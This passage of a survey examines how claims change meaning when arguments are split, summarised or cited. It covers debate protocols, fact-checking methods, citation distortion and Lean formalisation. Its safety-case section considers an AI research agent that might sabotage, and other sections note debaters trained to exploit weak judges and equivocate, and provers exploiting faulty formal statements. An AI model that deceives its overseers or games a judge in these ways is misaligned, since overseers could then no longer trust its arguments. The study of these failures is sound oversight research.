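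But suppose none of the 66 papers tested the assumption, and all of them just fit it. A judge who sees one paper and the sentence "this paper supports the assumption" could reasonably say yes every time. Bob's chance of catching Alice then falls from at least 1/4 to zero, although the argument is still stable by the official measure. This case is probably more common, because arguments that pass a stability test tend to have many similar pieces of evidence, and a debater will usually describe similar evidence with the same words.

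The guarantee also weakens with depth. If each subclaim at the bottom has a probability ε of failing in the sense that the argument needs, and ρ is 4 at every level, the claim one level up fails with probability at most 4ε. Four levels up, the limit is 256ε, which is informative only if it is below 1, meaning ε is below about 0.4%.

Prover-estimator debate can penalise an estimator for detecting an equivocation. Suppose the estimator gives "Marta is qualified" a probability of 20% because the claim is false in the sense the argument needs. If the debate ends with this subclaim, a person who takes it to mean that Marta may serve as a warden will accept it. The prover can then say that 20% was too low and collect 0.8 of the final stake. Training would teach the estimator to predict how people read isolated sentences.

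The last round has a safeguard similar to cross-examination. The prover must supply the evidence for the final subclaim without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't adapt that evidence to the line of attack. But the person judging the evidence doesn't see the rest of the debate either, so they may read the words in a sense that doesn't support the rest of the argument.

One remedy would fit into Li and colleagues' protocol without changing the mathematics. The rule for combining subclaims may reject a decomposition that is correct but hard to verify, so it could also reject one that leaves an important word undefined. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system that makes definitions a formal part of the argument. Each definition fixes the meaning of one term and has a strength, and no assumption or evidence that uses the term can be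 stronger than its definition. If an opponent weakens the definition of "qualified" to 0.4, everything that relies on the word is capped at 0.4. Debaters therefore have a reason to attack vague definitions, which they lack in a protocol that scores only the truth of subclaims.

The OpenAI team had used a simpler method for its physics problems, letting debaters ask a "question-definer", who hadn't seen the debate, what the wording of the original problem meant. Someone in a similar role could rule on the wording of subclaims, though a long argument would contain many more wordings to rule on.

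### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how debate might contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The case rests on four claims:

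- Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The sketch assumes that the debaters don't hold back winning strategies during training, that the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, and that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. If a question has no stable decomposition, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

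Equivocation is a problem for the assumption about human judgements, and therefore for the claim that good debaters are honest. The sketch can tolerate occasional mistakes because the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and its developers keep training it. But if an ambiguous word helps a debater win, training will encourage debaters to use it, and the resulting errors won't be occasional.

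One of the sketch's sample tasks is to improve a method that makes a model unlearn something by disabling part of the model. "Unlearned" could mean that the model no longer answers questions about the subject, or that nobody could get it to. Suppose a report shows only that the model no longer answers questions about how to make a weapon, then recommends releasing it because it has "unlearned" how to make one. Each subclaim might pass a careful check, and the recommendation could still be dangerous.

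### Recent experiments with weaker judges

The protocols in recent experiments are much simpler than those in the theory. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, only the proposer argued.

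The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and measured judges with a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points in three of the five model pairings, though one of the 14.0-point gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairings showed no significant change.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts from the consultancy conditions. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%. A judge that so rarely checks for itself would be little help against equivocation, because an honest debater's accusation that a word has changed its meaning sounds much like a false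 one.

In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In the physics debates, though, dishonest debaters relied on their replies to change what a word meant. The programming and puzzle tasks probably gave debaters little opportunity to do this, since a program has to pass its tests and a puzzle's answer has to match exactly. Elasky and colleagues mostly attribute the judges' errors to adopting the proposer's view of a puzzle or taking shortcuts with a program. The debates did reveal a different problem with meaning, because some tasks in another programming benchmark had written specifications that didn't match their tests.

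*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used looser, factual statements. Its five human experiments had 507 participants in total. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, then chose again after either an exchange between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or an exchange with a single copy. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% wasn't significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy.

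Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could have been chance. For people, a vote weighted by confidence did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Such a vote might not do as well against equivocation, because a judge who has settled on one reading of a word has no particular reason to feel unsure.

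The experiment doesn't show how well judges handle ambiguity, because its rule about consistent arguments was meant to keep ambiguity out. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts verify them, so some wrong answers could reflect unclear wording rather than a persuasive falsehood.

### When the experts have to agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models cooperate instead of compete. The models started with different answers, one of them correct, to a hard multiple-choice question. They looked for the point that caused their disagreement and could change their answers over as many as five turns. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

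Across 620 cases with older models, the judge averaged 62.1% accuracy when the experts cooperated, 57.0% when it read two independent explanations, 49.2% when the experts debated, and 19.6% with no help. Cooperation also beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons in which each expert was initially right about half the time.

The judge contributed very little to this. The experts ended up agreeing at least 96% of the time, and in a separate count, one of the judges adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. In the main comparison, always taking the stronger expert's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time on average, slightly better than the whole procedure.

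Cooperating experts have less reason to exploit an ambiguous word, and when they look for the source of a disagreement, they may discover that they meant different things by the word. But they can also agree on a sentence that each understands differently. Multiple-choice questions limit this, because both experts must at least pick the same option. A long report has no such options, and a judge who accepts almost any agreement would accept one in which the experts agree only on the wording.

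Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow their instructions, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both cooperation and debate. They classify failures by which expert changed its answer, not by what misled it. In the condition with two independent explanations, the judge had instructions to look for internal consistency, including in the definitions of variables, but the results don't separate the effect of that instruction from the rest.

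### What the records of mistakes leave out

None of these three experiments treats ambiguity or a shifted claim as a main category of error, and earlier studies of mistaken verdicts don't isolate either one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people argued about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. The researchers gave each of the judge's mistakes one or more labels. The honest debater could have used the evidence better in 46% of these cases, the judge stopped too early in 25%, the judge misread the question in 17%, and the debate was confusing in 4%. Misreading the question is the closest of these to equivocation, but it doesn't require a word to change its meaning during the argument.

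Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers attributed most of the debate errors to the debater arguing for the correct answer, chiefly for choosing poor quotations. Some of these errors might involve equivocation, since failing to quote the passage that showed what a word originally meant would fall into the same category. To find such cases, someone would have to reread the transcripts and compare how each side used the important words.

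Training could also make equivocation more common than it is in these transcripts. None of the three 2026 experiments trained its debaters to win. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. If changing a word's meaning is an easy way to exploit the judge, it may become frequent only after a model has had thousands of debates to discover it.

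## How do claims merge or grow stronger when text is split, summarised and cited?

Automatic fact-checking is probably the largest working example of checking by parts. Software splits a text into short claims, looks each one up, and combines the results. Researchers have measured how this process misses some failures closely related to equivocation. Studies of citations and summaries also show how claims get stronger as people and models pass them on.

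### Scoring a text fact by fact

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that many later systems adapt. It deals with long texts, such as biographies, in which a language model mixes true and false statements. A model first splits the text into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each. A person or another model then checks each fact against a source such as Wikipedia. The score of a text y is a simple fraction:

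f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in y)

If Wikipedia supports 27 of the 30 facts in a biography, the biography scores 90%. The score doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states the method's assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is not open to dispute, every fact has equal weight, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The fraction also relies on the assumption that true facts add up to a true text, which Chiang and Lee (2024) test in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*.

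### One name, several people

Chiang and Lee asked Llama 2, an open model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. Each statement has support in one of the two articles, so the biography scores 100% when its statements are checked separately, although it describes a man who never existed.

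In logical notation, with B(x) for "x is a Dick Hanley born in 1936" and D(x) for "x is a Dick Hanley who died in 1970", the fact-checker establishes

∃x B(x) ∧ ∃x D(x)

but a reader takes the biography to mean

∃x (B(x) ∧ D(x)).

This is the same gap as in the argument about Marta, except that the ambiguous expression is a name that could refer to more than one person.

To see how common this was, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belonged to about 4.6 people on average. For each name, they gave models five passages retrieved from Wikipedia and asked for a biography. FActScore gave 100% to one biography that began with the historian and explorer John Hemming, then attributed to him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

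Their corrected score, D-FActScore, groups together all the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that fits the group best and checks the whole group against that article alone. In effect, the checker has to choose one sense of the name and keep it. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways, and Chiang and Lee also built an automatic version:

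| Model | FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (human) | D-FActScore (automatic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

The correction reverses the ranking of Llama and Tulu. Llama was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, so its individual facts were accurate, but it often combined sentences from articles about different people. Each biography seemed to describe one person but drew on articles about 1.7 people on average. The automatic version found a much smaller drop for Llama than the annotators did, so it probably missed many of the biographies that mixed people together.

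These models are long out of date, and newer ones may well confuse fewer people. The repair is more interesting than the error rates because it shows what is needed to enforce a single reading. It works because Wikipedia already lists the people "Dick Hanley" could refer to and has a separate article for each. Nobody has made a similar list of meanings for "completed" or "qualified" in a safety officer's report.

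### True facts, false connections

A false causal link can also join true facts into a false text. Chiang and Lee give the example of a claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. If a model splits this claim into a fact about Tokyo and a fact about Mount Fuji, both pass, but the split drops the word "because", so nobody checks the causal link. D-FActScore doesn't catch this either.

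The order of sentences can also mislead. Suppose a hospital report contains these two statements:

1. A nurse gave the patient penicillin.
2. The patient's daughter told the ward about an allergy to penicillin.

In this order, the nurse seems to have made an understandable mistake, but if the report puts the daughter's warning first, the nurse seems negligent. Both versions split into the same two facts, so a checker that scores the facts separately must give them the same score. Researchers have tested fact-checkers on false accounts of this kind, built entirely from true statements, and methods that check small units detect them poorly.

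The false connection in the Tokyo sentence is an explicit inference, which splitting removes. In the hospital report, the connection is never explicit. Neither case involves a word that changes its meaning, but both show that decomposition can lose the connection that needed checking, however well the judges do their work.

### Adding context to each claim

The usual repair, called decontextualisation, is to rewrite each fact so that it makes sense by itself. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) take the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a document about another woman of that name could seem to confirm the claim. The rewritten fact has to say "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

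But adding too much detail can make the checker reject a true claim. If the claim also gives her date of birth and her club, a document that correctly reports the medal may not mention either. Gunjal and Durrett therefore look for a "molecular fact", which has one clear meaning by itself and adds as little as possible. Among rewrites that make the meaning clear, the best is the one that the most documents would fully support.

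To produce a molecular fact, a language model first decides whether the subject of a claim is ambiguous and what would distinguish it, such as a profession, then adds that detail. The method was tested on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, rested on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% with bare atomic facts and 74.7% with molecular facts. The checker still accepted most of the unsupported claims, 78% as atomic facts and 61% as molecular facts.

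A simpler instruction to add context did slightly better overall, at 76.2%. But when people examined a sample of 25 claims, 56% of its rewrites contained unnecessary information, compared with 24% of the molecular facts. Another 24% of the molecular facts were still ambiguous.

Extra detail also makes errors harder to locate. Suppose a source says an album came out in 2018 but doesn't say it is a compilation. If the claim "the album was released in 2018" becomes "the compilation album was released in 2018", the checker rejects the whole claim, and a reader may conclude that the date is wrong. In a controlled test of two rewriting methods, Gunjal and Durrett found this kind of problem in 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, which would be roughly one to four claims in a biography with 40 facts.

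*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a complex claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers, which is meant to preserve context while still showing which part is wrong. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" might have one qualifier for the year and another for the exclusion of overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets two thirds of the credit instead of none. On 157 biographies, its scores were closer to human scores than those of two other methods with all five models tested, though the differences were small.

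Partial credit makes sense for grading a biography, but it could be dangerous for grading an argument. In the consultant's report about cycling, the most important words in the claim are "is associated with". A score that treats their omission as one small error among several correct details would hide the error that invalidates the conclusion.

Who adds the context also matters for equivocation. Suppose a model rewrites the steps about Marta one at a time. It might write "Marta is qualified, meaning that she may serve as a warden" in step 2, and "Marta is qualified, meaning that she has a warden's skills" in step 3. Both steps would be correct and clear, but the argument would be as bad as before. The rewriting would still help, because the two senses would now be worded differently, but someone would have to compare the steps to see that they don't match.

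### Claims accepted for their most prominent part

A judge given the evidence and a clear claim may still check only part of the claim. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut in which a model checks only the most prominent part of a claim against the evidence and bases its decision on that.

Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure by eight points in patients under 60 and by one point in older patients. Someone claims that the drug lowers blood pressure and helps both age groups about equally. A reader can easily confirm the first half of the claim from a single sentence of the trial report, but has to compare two results to reject the second half.

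Older tests couldn't reveal the shortcut, because their false claims usually came from changing one obvious element, such as a number or the direction of a trend. The researchers built harder tests from clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. They took a true claim, mapped the observations behind it and the conclusions drawn from combining them, and then corrupted one of those conclusions, for example by overgeneralising it, while keeping the individual observations correct. People then removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left about 200 claims for each type of evidence.

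All eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. The drop ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on tables to 26.7 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, where accuracy on false claims fell from 87.3% to 60.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had smaller drops on trial reports and tables, but it also rejected many true claims. On charts, it accepted only 52.6% of the true claims.

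The researchers then gave the models a list of the relevant observations. This made no consistent difference, so the models' main difficulty wasn't finding the facts. Explanations of how the observations combine did help. When the models also received the correct final conclusion, they rejected nearly all the false claims about trial reports and tables.

They also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list the subclaims and accept the claim only if the evidence supported every one. The model then caught more false claims but also rejected more true ones, and the trade-off between the two kinds of error stayed about the same. Telling a judge to check every part may therefore make it more sceptical without making it better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

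Overgeneralising a claim strengthens it. In these tests the judge could see the original evidence, so the results apply when someone has already found the right earlier passage and placed it beside the later claim. Even then, a judge may confirm that the two are about the same drug and the same effect, but miss that the later claim omits "in patients under 60".

### When is a split safe?

Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works for a survey of formal methods in fact-checking and found no criterion for deciding which ways of splitting a text preserve its truth. They note that their search could have missed some work.

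One natural requirement is that the text entails each of the smaller claims and the smaller claims together entail the text, with every expression keeping the same sense throughout. The second entailment matters most to an overseer, because it lets a judge who has accepted the smaller claims accept the whole text. The facts about Dick Hanley fail it, since each could be true of a different man. The facts about Tokyo and Mount Fuji also fail it.

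Kekatos and colleagues suggest stating the property in natural logic and then testing existing methods against it. Natural logic has rules for what follows from an ordinary sentence when someone replaces a word with a broader or narrower one, so it seems well suited to catching claims that grow stronger. For example, its rules allow replacing "spruces" with "trees" in "some spruces are sick" but not in "all spruces are sick". Kekatos and colleagues also warn that a split could preserve truth and still mislead, because readers infer more than a text strictly says. The reordered hospital report is an example.

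In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) describe a program that splits compound sentences and then repairs the pieces. They proved that, given a perfect grammatical parser, their repair rules never increase the number of pieces that still contain two statements, and that the process always stops. When a language model does the repairs instead, it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. These results do not show that the pieces mean the same as the original.

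Their program checks that names, places, dates and figures survive, because losing one can reverse a verdict, but it doesn't check for "may", "some" or "is associated with". A separate score uses numerical representations of sentences to measure how similar the pieces are in meaning to reference claims. As in the spare pump example, similarity doesn't guarantee entailment. "May cause" could easily score as very similar to "causes" without entailing it.

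Adding context doesn't close this gap. Kekatos and colleagues note that the usual rewriting to add context settles who or what a claim refers to, but leaves open how many cases it covers, which population and period it concerns, how the result was measured, and which version of the data it relies on. These details tend to disappear when a claim grows stronger.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

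Scientists also work from parts of an argument when they rely on a paper's statement without repeating its experiments. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg collected every statement of the belief in 242 papers and the 675 citations linking the papers.

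Within this literature there was a more specific claim, that the protein builds up before other signs of the disease appear. One paper had suggested it as a hypothesis, and two later papers cited that paper for stronger versions:

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The deposits "**may represent early** changes of IBM" | |
| First restatement | "The appearance of Aβ-positive, non-congophilic deposits **precedes** vacuolization in IBM muscle fibers" | "May" has gone, and "early" has become "precedes" |
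| Strongest restatement | "our previous studies **demonstrated** that abnormalities of βAPP precede **other changes** including congophilia" | "Demonstrated" is new, and "vacuolization" has become "other changes" |

IBM is the muscle disease and Aβ is β amyloid. Vacuolization is the formation of small cavities in muscle fibres, and congophilia means that tissue takes up a dye used to detect amyloid. The strongest version also changes the claim from deposits of Aβ to abnormalities of βAPP, the larger protein that Aβ comes from.

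Dropping "may" clearly strengthens the claim. Replacing "early" with "precedes" does too, because something can happen early in a disease and still come after something else. The word "demonstrated" adds a claim about the evidence, which the three cited papers don't support. Two offered only a hypothesis, and the third didn't address what came first.

Both restatements cite the source directly, so a checker could have caught the change in one step by comparing either with the source. However, a checker who only asked whether the claim appears in the published literature would find plenty of support. Greenberg found the claim in 27 papers, stated as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, with 37 supporting citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

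A similar change happened to a paper that found βAPP or β amyloid in only two of five patients, and in only a "few fibres" of those two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 supportive citation paths, which are chains in which each paper cites the next.

If ten papers cite a review and the review cites four experiments, there are 40 two-step citation paths from the papers to the experiments. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by the same research group. A reader who found the claim in many places could easily mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

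Authors also cited selectively. Four experimental papers that supported the belief, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to the main experimental evidence. Six papers with evidence against it received the other 6%. Three of these six examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Comparing a claim with its cited source wouldn't reveal this bias, because the contrary papers are left out of the citations.

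Greenberg's study shows that a strengthened claim can persist for years among experts who could have looked up the original sentence. Greenberg studied only one belief, chosen because it mattered for patients' care, so the study doesn't show how often hypotheses come to be cited as facts elsewhere.

### Summaries that say more than the study

Language models now write many of the summaries through which people meet scientific results. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a result. The report about cycling can illustrate them:

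- "Cyclists at the firm took fewer sick days" becomes "cyclists at the firm take fewer sick days", which moves the finding from past to present.
- "The 40 cyclists in the study" becomes "cyclists", which drops the number and describes a whole category.
- "Cyclists took fewer sick days" becomes "employers should encourage cycling", which turns a finding into advice.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Asking it to work step by step raised the number to 75, and asking it to avoid inaccuracies raised it to 80. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested with different instructions, the request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Perhaps the request led the models to write more authoritatively, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

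LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 69% to 73% of cases, while the three Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts. Several of the newer models did worse than the older ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles.

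These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates may be quite different today. The measure is also strict, because changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as overgeneralising even if the evidence justifies it. Peters and Chin-Yee only compared each summary with its original and didn't judge whether any conclusion was warranted. This is the right comparison for drift, because if the argument established only the narrow claim, a later step can't assume the broad one, even if it is true.

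The most common change was from a stated quantity to a whole category. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that a sentence such as "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children. So a summary can make a claim both stronger and more ambiguous. A judge who checks "cyclists take fewer sick days" against a firm's records may read it as being about the cyclists in those records, while another judge, who has to decide whether persuading drivers to cycle would help, may read it as being about cyclists in general. If both judges accept the sentence, the summary has created an equivocation that wasn't in the original.

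### From one agent to the next

Many AI systems now repeat this process automatically. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes pipelines in which one agent researches a question, another analyses the findings, a third writes the report and a fourth reviews it. In the design it examines, each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents or any indication of how certain the findings are.

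In one example, the research agent gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when it was $63.1 billion. The analyst then reports "an 8.3% YoY increase", which implies that the previous year's figure was about $65.7 billion. If that figure was right, costs actually fell by about 4%. A reviewer who repeated the analyst's calculation would find no mistake in it, and a report that gave only the percentage would no longer contain the false number.

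Checking the first agent's work against the company's accounts would catch this error, but the same pipeline could also drop a qualification. If the researcher writes that deposits "may represent early changes" and the analyst shortens this to "early changes", the writer cannot tell that the first version was a guess. A doctor reading about myositis could open the cited paper and find the word "may", but the reviewer in this pipeline has no document to check.

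Passing on a confidence score would help a little, but a number doesn't show which part of a claim is uncertain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* proposes giving the next agent a representation drawn from the first agent's internal state, so that information about the first agent's uncertainty isn't lost in a summary. Another model might be able to use this representation, but a human judge couldn't read it and would still depend on the wording.

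## What does a proof assistant guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Much recent AI work on mathematics uses one named Lean. In a Lean proof, a claim can't change between where it is established and where it is used, as it can when someone summarises or cites it in ordinary language. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

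### One definition for "between"

Each name in a Lean proof refers to one definition, and each lemma, a theorem that later proofs rely on, has a fixed statement. If a step needs the claim that cycling reduces sick days, and the author cites a lemma that cycling is associated with fewer sick days, Lean reports an error because the two statements don't match. A small program called the kernel checks every inference in the finished proof against a short list of rules, regardless of how a person or an AI system found the proof.

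The argument that there are five primes up to 10, which depended on the meaning of "between", looks like this in Lean. Lines starting with two dashes are comments for human readers.

```lean
-- The primes up to 10.
def primes : List Nat := [2, 3, 5, 7]

-- "Between a and b" means more than a and at most b.
def between (a b n : Nat) : Bool := a < n && n ≤ b

-- The number of primes between a and b.
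def count (a b : Nat) : Nat := (primes.filter (between a b)).length

-- Accepted: 2, 3 and 5 are between 0 and 5.
theorem line1 : count 0 5 = 3 := by decide

-- Accepted: the two parts add up to the whole, 3 + 1 = 4.
theorem adding : count 0 5 + count 5 10 = count 0 10 := by decide

-- Rejected: this needs 5 to count as "between 5 and 10".
theorem line2 : count 5 10 = 2 := by decide
```

With `by decide`, Lean checks the claim by calculation. If the author changes `a < n` to `a ≤ n`, so that "between" includes both ends, Lean accepts `line2` but rejects `adding`, because 3 + 2 isn't 4. The author could also write a second definition under a new name and use each where it helps. Readers could then see the two names in the text, and Lean would reject any step that treats the two definitions as the same without a proof.

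A proof assistant saves a judge a lot of reading. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Some of those theorems may have misleading names, but that can't make the proof invalid, because Lean uses only what each theorem states. To know what was proved, a reader only needs the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which here involve little more than whole numbers, addition and powers.

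The guarantee holds only if the kernel checks the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one search command report success without producing a theorem that had passed the usual kernel check. The bug appeared in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. The kernel could also have bugs, which is one reason to run several kernels. According to a presentation from the Lean project (2026), disagreements between independently written kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

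A dishonest prover could also redefine a word in the theorem or add the conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures, guards against both with a program named Comparator. Comparator keeps a trusted copy of each conjecture and requires the submitted theorem and every definition it depends on to match that copy exactly. It also allows only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

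### Where ordinary language meets Lean

The example above relies on a hand-typed list of primes. If the author had included 9 by mistake, Lean would have accepted `line2`, since 7 and 9 are both between 5 and 10, and the false conclusion that there are "five primes up to 10" would have followed. The comment and the name `primes` have no effect on the proof.

Some of Lean's arithmetic conventions make this kind of mistake easy. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics has no answer. Subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also returns zero.

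Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a town's tank holds enough fuel for a pump, and writes that supply minus demand is never less than zero. If both are natural numbers, Lean accepts a proof of this for every town, because its natural-number subtraction gives 0 whenever the result would otherwise be negative. A tank with 300 litres therefore passes even if the pump needs 400. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the tank holds enough fuel. The engineer should have written that demand is at most supply.

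Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such hazards on five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The checks covered 10,318 problems, counting different versions of each set separately, and produced 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. A warning means only that the program found no condition ruling out the bad case, so many are harmless. But in 398 cases, Ammanamanchi and colleagues had a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. About half of these seem to come from one release that declared its problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it.

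Punctuation can change a statement too. In one school problem, the formal version was meant to state that the terms a + kd add up to 70 as k runs from 0 to 4, so 5a + 10d = 70. Because a + kd was not in parentheses, Lean applied the sum only to a, which gave 5a + kd = 70, with k as an unrelated number. *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model accepted this translation when asked to compare it with the original.

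Other translations use the wrong concept. One algebra exercise concerns two rearrangements of a set that move no element in common and, when combined, leave every element in place. The Lean version instead required each element to be moved by exactly one of them. No pair can meet both conditions, because the combination moves any element that only one of them moves. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and Lean would accept any conclusion from its conditions.

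Some assumptions go unstated because everyone in the field makes them. One textbook asks for a proof that every operator of a certain kind has a square root, and assumes throughout that its spaces have finitely many dimensions. The Lean version states this condition, so the human experts counted that version as faithful. Zhao and colleagues counted the condition as an addition, since the exercise doesn't mention it. Both positions are reasonable, and they differ over how much of the book's context counts as part of the exercise.

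The original may also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy whose stated solution had two variables swapped, and a faithful translation would preserve that error.

### Erdős problems that were easier than they looked

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Many of the problems now have Lean statements, so an AI system can try them without anyone having to read its proof.

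In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem asks about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of other numbers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), an online discussion that Nguyễn started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that the problem had two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and had not addressed the harder one, from a 1996 paper.

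Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result. It also quotes Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who believed the Lean statement was faithful to the website, and even a little stronger. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalisation, but that is hard to reconcile with Bloom's account. The translation into Lean seems to have been accurate. The claim had changed earlier, between Erdős's own papers, and apparently nobody noticed for almost thirty years.

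Problem 480 is a clearer case of a bad translation. It asks whether every infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers from 0 to 1 has infinitely many pairs m and n for which

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

The Lean version mistakenly required m rather than n to be nonzero. If n is 0, the left side is the distance from xₘ to itself, which is 0. The right side divides by zero, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the inequality holds for any sequence. Aristotle found a trivial proof, which the mathematician John Baez also attributes to the formalisation error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also mention a missing hypothesis in problem 56 and point out that AI provers are therefore good at finding faulty statements.

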